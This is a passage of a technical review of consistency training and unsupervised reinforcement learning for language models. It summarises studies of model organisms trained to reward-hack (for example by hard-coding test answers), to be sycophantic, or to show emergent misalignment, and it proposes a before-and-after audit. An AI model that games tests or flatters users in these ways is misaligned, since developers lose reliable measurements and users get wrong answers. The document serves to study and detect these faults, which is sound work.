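The early gain comes largely from a model giving its most common answer to each problem more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples on two thirds of the problems, and in 20% on the rest, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Its average accuracy is 47%. If it always gave its most common answer, its accuracy would be 67%, although it would have learned no new mathematics.

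He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how quickly this can happen. If the favourite answer has probability $p$, an update can raise it to at most

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% could reach 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a similar proof.

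He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and in the other three it changed whether the top answer was right. But when they trained the model on each of six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, its answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right.

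This sharpening explains how a model becomes confidently wrong on particular problems, but not why it gives the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward allows this, because a model that ignores the question can give answers that all match. Like always declining, this is a degenerate solution, and here there is no score for correct answers to discourage it.

Careful tuning only delays the collapse. He et al. tested majority voting and four rewards for confidence, and varied settings such as the penalty for changing the model. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward led the model to write very short answers, and two others led it to repeat itself.

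### Remedies for collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, checked the model against their correct answers during training, and chose the stopping point where accuracy peaked. This worked well because accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step. The method requires some correct answers, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

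They also took the majority answers from the original model once, before training, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer earns the full reward, because the labels differ between problems. Fixing the labels protects against this collapse, but the model can still learn the original model's mistakes, which the labels contain.

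Another option is to train on problems where the model's answers already mostly agree. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, selected by this agreement without an answer key, avoided the collapse for three passes through the data. The model's accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. Very small training sets also seem safe. When the model was trained on a test of 30 problems, it soon settled on an answer to each, and the reward then did little to change it further.

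*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) may explain why size matters. It attributes the collapse to what the problems have in common, which causes training on one to change the answers to others as well. The collapse gets worse as the number of problems grows. Removing the general drift towards one answer didn't preserve the network's accuracy, because a different shared drift replaced it.

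#### Agreement across paraphrases

*Co-rewarding* (2025) bases the reward on two wordings of each question. In the formula given by He and colleagues, a reply earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. An answer that is popular under only one wording therefore earns less. In tests on three small Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply under ordinary majority voting but stayed stable with this method, for both the original and the reworded questions.

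This result is promising for training on a consistency relation, but the method still allows the degenerate solution. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every paraphrase, so it earns both points. The method may make that behaviour harder to reach, or may only delay it. He and colleagues tested five rewards for collapse, but not this one. A developer who uses the method should still check some answers against an outside source.

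#### Checks from outside the model

He et al. think that rewards from outside the model are more promising in the long run. For example, running code against tests or verifying each step of a proof with a proof checker gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and in their early experiments with rewards based on checking, performance improved steadily without the usual collapse.

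*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear when training without correct answers can replace training with them. It cites work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, or because they had already seen the test problems. A comparison therefore needs both a control with a meaningless reward and test problems written after the model's training data ends.

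Outside checks work much better for mathematics and code than for the questions people usually ask an assistant. A program can detect that two answers about a shop's opening hours contradict each other, but it can't determine which one to keep without the shop's real hours. For salary advice, where several figures are acceptable, people would have to review a sample of replies during training to check whether the model was still giving useful figures or had started giving everyone the same one.

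## Checking what the training has made stable

A model that flatters everyone is more stable than one that flatters only some users. A consistency score alone therefore can't show which behaviour has become stable, so a developer has to check this after training a model for consistency. The most direct evidence comes from tests that Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), ran on models with known faults.

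### Four faults and seven methods

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show one known fault so that they can study the fault. Africa and Mani made four kinds. The last column shows how often the fault appeared, on average, before any consistency training.

| Fault | Training that produced it | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in how work is scored) | Replies that cheat, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests | 24 tasks that can be cheated | 76.1% |
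| Emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the topic of training) | Subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation (relying on a misleading pattern) | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a good rating | Reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |

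They made each kind of organism five times from each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and once from each of two 70-billion-parameter models, for a total of 108.

In five of the seven consistency methods, the organism writes new replies and the researchers fine-tune it on them:

- Self-Confidence samples three replies and keeps the one the model finds most probable.
- Diverse-Decoding produces three replies by different sampling procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
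- Multi-View keeps a reply only if it agrees with the model's reply in at least one other format.
- Self-Refinement has the model write a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own reply from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the text.

The other two methods are BCT, which matches a model's outputs between clean and wrapped prompts, and ACT, which matches its activations. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned organisms on their own most probable reply to each prompt, without comparing or scoring anything.

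This table shows the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters. The figures in brackets are the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
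| Multi-View | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | −13.2 (70%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +9.5 (30%) | +18.8 (10%) |
| Plain self-training | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

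The figures for the first five methods and for plain self-training come from the paper's appendix, because the main text and the captions sometimes disagree. For example, the text says Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 21.5 points and in 74% of runs. These figures probably include the two 70-billion-parameter runs, since 20 successes out of 25 is 80% and 20 out of 27 is 74%. The paper also gives a total of 602 runs, but its tables of significance tests add up to 682. The text gives 80 runs for BCT and ACT together, while the tables list 80 for each.

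Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but six of the seven methods increased sycophancy on average. The results varied widely between models. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 61.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but none of the five methods that generate new replies reduced it by more than 0.7 points in GPT-OSS-20B.

#### A broken model can look cured

The largest improvements in the table need checking, because BCT and ACT may have damaged the models. According to one appendix table, models scored about 52% on MMLU after each of the other five methods, but only 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT. Guessing would give 25%. A damaged model would pass a test for reward hacking if it could no longer write code well enough to solve the task or cheat. The sycophancy judge had to label every reply, even a garbled one, as either agreeing with the user or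 correcting the error.

The accuracy figures are unreliable. Another table lists Mistral-7B's average across the five methods as 24.9%, which can't be true if each method averaged about 52% with so little variation. But some models perform no better than chance in both tables, so the 55-point fall in reward hacking is weak evidence that ACT taught a model to stop cheating.

The prompts may have contributed to the damage. Irpan and colleagues' version of ACT compares activations only over the ending that two prompts share. In one of Africa and Mani's example pairs, the clean prompt ends with "of 56 and 21" and the wrapped prompt ends with "Is this right?", so ACT has almost nothing useful to compare.

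### Does choosing among replies cause the change?

Some consistency methods generate several candidate replies and train on the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a reply with score $s$ is faulty. Africa and Mani prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring of $k$ independent candidates is at least as likely to be faulty as a randomly chosen one, and increasing $k$ can't make it less likely. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, both conclusions reverse. The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

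Suppose half of a model's candidates score high and are faulty 50% of the time, while the rest score low and are faulty 30% of the time. A random candidate is faulty 40% of the time. The best of three is a low scorer only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so its fault rate is

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times50\%+\tfrac{1}{8}\times30\%=47.5\%$$

With more candidates, the rate approaches 50% but can't exceed it. If the high scorers were instead the ones faulty 30% of the time, choosing the best of three would reduce the rate from 40% to 32.5%.

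The curve therefore limits how much selection can change the fault rate of the chosen replies. In Africa and Mani's example curve for reward hacking, the fault rate ranged only from 47% to 56% between groups of replies with different scores, so selection could change it by at most 9 points. Most of their other curves also varied by less than 10 points. The theorem applies only to the chosen replies, and a model's own fault rate may change by more or less than theirs when it trains on them.

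The paper seems to misread its clearest slope. It reports that, for reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, the highest-scoring replies were the least faulty. It treats this as evidence that selection would increase the fault, but the theorem implies that selection should reduce it. Consistency training did reduce reward hacking in this model, by 14.9 points on average.

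#### Why the training replies may matter more

Africa and Mani think the main cause is a shift in the training distribution. The replies a method collects can differ as a group from what the model normally writes, and fine-tuning on them changes the model even if nobody chooses between candidates. For example, a model may write more carefully when the prompt asks it to improve a draft, and training on the improved versions could make it write that way all the time.

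Besides the flat curves, their evidence includes a test in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B model organisms that hacked rewards, using between 1 and 16 candidates per prompt. Self-Rewarding reduced the fault by 22.0 points with one candidate and 7.3 points with sixteen, but did not reduce it with eight. Self-Confidence reduced it by 17.1 points with one candidate and 9.8 points with sixteen. Selection can't explain the gains with one candidate, because there is nothing to choose from.

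In another test, the researchers replaced half of the training replies with replies from a different model. The average reduction grew from 19.5 to 39.0 points with replies from the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, but shrank from 24.9 to 2.4 with replies from the stronger 70-billion-parameter version. The source clearly mattered, and the stronger one was worse. However, the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for both of these tests, and a rate that low can't fall by 39 points. Elsewhere it gives about 76% for the same kind of organism, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

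Plain self-training is the best control, because it changes the training replies without comparing or scoring them. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as reliably as the consistency methods. On average it left sycophancy almost unchanged, while Self-Confidence, Multi-View, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that changing the training replies reduces reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and that scoring and selection contribute to the increase in sycophancy.

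The conclusion about sycophancy is less secure. Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding increased it the most, but neither chooses between candidates as used in the main experiment. Diverse-Decoding does choose, and its average effect was slightly negative. Compared with plain self-training on matching organisms, only Multi-View was significantly worse ($p=0.042$, uncorrected for testing several methods). Plain self-training reduced sycophancy in only 30% of runs. It also used the model's most probable reply, while most of the other methods sampled at random, and that difference might matter too. The paper gives a formula for the size of the distribution shift but reports no measurements of it, and Africa and Mani accept that a complete causal account is still missing.

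### Why similar training reduced sycophancy elsewhere

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT made models less sycophantic, while Africa and Mani found the opposite. The main difference is the starting model. As Africa and Mani point out, Irpan and colleagues began with models whose replies to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so those replies were good to copy. Africa and Mani's model organisms agreed with a user's wrong answer 77.6% of the time. These models' own replies were often sycophantic, so training on them would reinforce the sycophancy.

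This explanation works best when the model writes its training replies to prompts that contain a user's answer. It is less convincing for BCT and ACT, because the paper's example of a clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor. That prompt contains no user's answer for the model to agree with, so the model's clean reply can't be sycophantic in the way the test measures.

Another experiment shows that BCT can remove a fault that researchers have trained into a model, provided the clean behaviour is sound. In inoculation prompting, a developer fine-tunes a model on examples of bad behaviour along with an instruction to behave that way, such as "you write insecure code". The model then tends to behave badly only when given that instruction, so anyone who restores it, or something like it, can bring the behaviour back. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with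 Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT to train such models to respond to the instruction as they would without it. In the fuller account by Gautam and colleagues, misaligned replies fell to nearly zero across three models when the instruction was present, and stayed near zero when it was absent. Paraphrases of the instruction also became less effective.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

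Africa and Mani also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using the five methods in which the model writes new replies. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that RLHF strongly protects a model from this increase. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts in the two versions, 16.0 and 14.9 points.

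The contrast comes from only one pair of models. Across all five models, the same methods raised sycophancy by 4.1 points on average. If each model contributed a fifth of the runs, the base Llama accounts for almost all of that increase, and sycophancy in the three models outside the pair rose by only about 0.3 points on average. Two of those three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also appear to be base models. The result is a good reason to check a base model before consistency training, but it doesn't show that base models in general become more sycophantic.

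#### Coherent and brittle faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces faults that take the same form in many situations and breaks up those that vary. Sycophancy is one simple habit, agreeing with the user, while each form of reward hacking exploits a particular loophole. Africa and Mani compared the training replies written by an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model and found about ten times as much divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

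This comparison might reflect the tasks more than the faults. Replies to greatest-common-divisor problems look much alike, whether or not they are sycophantic. When Africa and Mani applied the five methods to the 70-billion-parameter organisms, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. They suggest that larger models may hack rewards more coherently. This is possible, but their explanation would be more convincing if someone measured a fault's coherence and used it to predict the result of training.

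### How far the results reach

The organisms got their faults from deliberate fine-tuning, sometimes on very few examples, so they may not resemble deployed models whose faults developed by accident. The 70-billion-parameter results come from one organism per model and fault, so the reversal for reward hacking is exploratory. The study also doesn't test deception, which is an important gap because Africa and Mani expect deception to be a coherent fault, the kind that by their account consistency training could reinforce.

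Language models judged several of the tests. To check the judge used to measure emergent misalignment, the researchers varied the score below which a reply counted as misaligned. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cutoff. At the usual cutoff, however, the main results for the same five methods show it falling in only about 60% of runs. The choice of cutoff may well be harmless, but this check doesn't show that it is.

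The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They treat each run as an independent coin toss, which makes a fall in sycophancy in only 43 of 174 runs extremely unlikely, but many runs share an organism and all of them come from seven models. The tests also don't count a run as a reduction if the rate stays the same. An organism that agreed with every wrong answer before and after training would count against the method, even though training hadn't made it worse.

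### An audit before and after training

None of these problems undermines Africa and Mani's main recommendation to test for faults after consistency training as well as before. A developer can do this in the following order.

The tester should measure faults on clean prompts before training. If the model often flatters users or gives unsafe advice on these prompts, ordinary training should correct that first, since the consistency training may copy it. The tester also needs prompts that could reveal each fault. The sycophancy organisms learned from only correct replies, so a test that only asked for greatest common divisors could have missed the fault. If the method will choose among candidates, the tester should also score a sample of them and compare the fault rates of high and low scorers. If the rates are similar, generating more candidates won't protect against the fault.

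Developers can check whether stability extends beyond the training data by holding out questions, cues and relations between prompts. Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on 6,000 pairs of prompts whose questions didn't appear in training, and tested safety advice on entirely different subjects from the training ones. Gautam and colleagues trained models to resist prompts that use biographical facts to make them adopt Hitler's persona, then tested them on 43 other personas. Holding out a relation is a harder test. For example, a developer who trains a model to ignore the user's opinion could test whether the model also gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation.

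The next step is to train a second copy by plain self-training, with the same prompts and amount of text, and to repeat both kinds of training several times. Repeats matter because the same condition can give different results. In Africa and Mani's test of replacement replies, the condition with no replies replaced appears twice, with average reductions of 19.5 and 24.9 points.

Score stability, accuracy, helpfulness and harm for the starting model and for both trained copies. Stability and the fault itself need separate scores. Han and colleagues, for example, define one rate for how often the model gives the same answer with and without the user's suggestion, and another for how often it gives the wrong answer that the user suggested. The tests for harm should go beyond the fault that the developer is trying to fix:

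- Matching MLP states stopped Gemma 3 27B from adopting harmful personas in Gautam and colleagues' tests, but made its behaviour worse with benign ones.
- In Africa and Mani's study, the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in their appendix treats a higher score as safer, but the main text and the benchmark's purpose point the other way.)

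Finally, the developer should set a limit for each score before looking at the results. Irpan and colleagues instead chose among training settings with a single score that combined safety and helpfulness. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this led them to choose a BCT setting that caused many extra refusals, although other settings kept more of the helpfulness with a smaller safety gain. With separate limits, the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The developer should also run the audit on a model of the same size as the one users will get, because the effect on reward hacking reversed at 70 billion parameters.

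#### A model that should fail

Suppose a university wants an assistant to check students' proofs, half of which are valid and half flawed. The developer trains it to give the same verdict whether or not the prompt includes the words "I wrote this". The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Before | Plain self-training | Consistency training | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict with and without "I wrote this" | 78% | 79% | 96% | At least 90% |
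| Same verdict with and without "My tutor approved this" (held out) | 80% | 80% | 91% | At least 85% |
| Opposite answers to "Is it valid?" and "Is there an error?" (held out) | 85% | 85% | 86% | At least 83% |
| Right verdicts on clean prompts | 80% | 79% | 72% | At least 79% |
| Flawed proofs called valid, clean prompt | 30% | 32% | 52% | At most 32% |
| Flawed proofs called valid, with "I wrote this" | 55% | 54% | 54% | At most 35% |
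| Harmless requests answered | 96% | 96% | 95% | At least 94% |
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 3% | 4% | At most 5% |

The consistency-trained model meets all three limits for stability, and the improvement carries over to a cue that was not used in training. The model also still answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. However, it now approves 52% of flawed proofs on clean prompts, up from 30% before training. Adding "I wrote this" now raises the approval rate for flawed proofs by only 2 points, down from 25, but this is almost entirely because verdicts on clean prompts got worse. Students who say they wrote the proof therefore get no better feedback than before, while other students get worse feedback.

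The plain self-training copy approves 32% of flawed proofs on clean prompts, so training on the model's own text explains little of the damage. The developer should reject the consistency-trained model, go back to the starting model, and use proofs that people have marked to teach it to find errors. Once its verdicts on clean prompts are good enough to copy, the developer can try the consistency training again.
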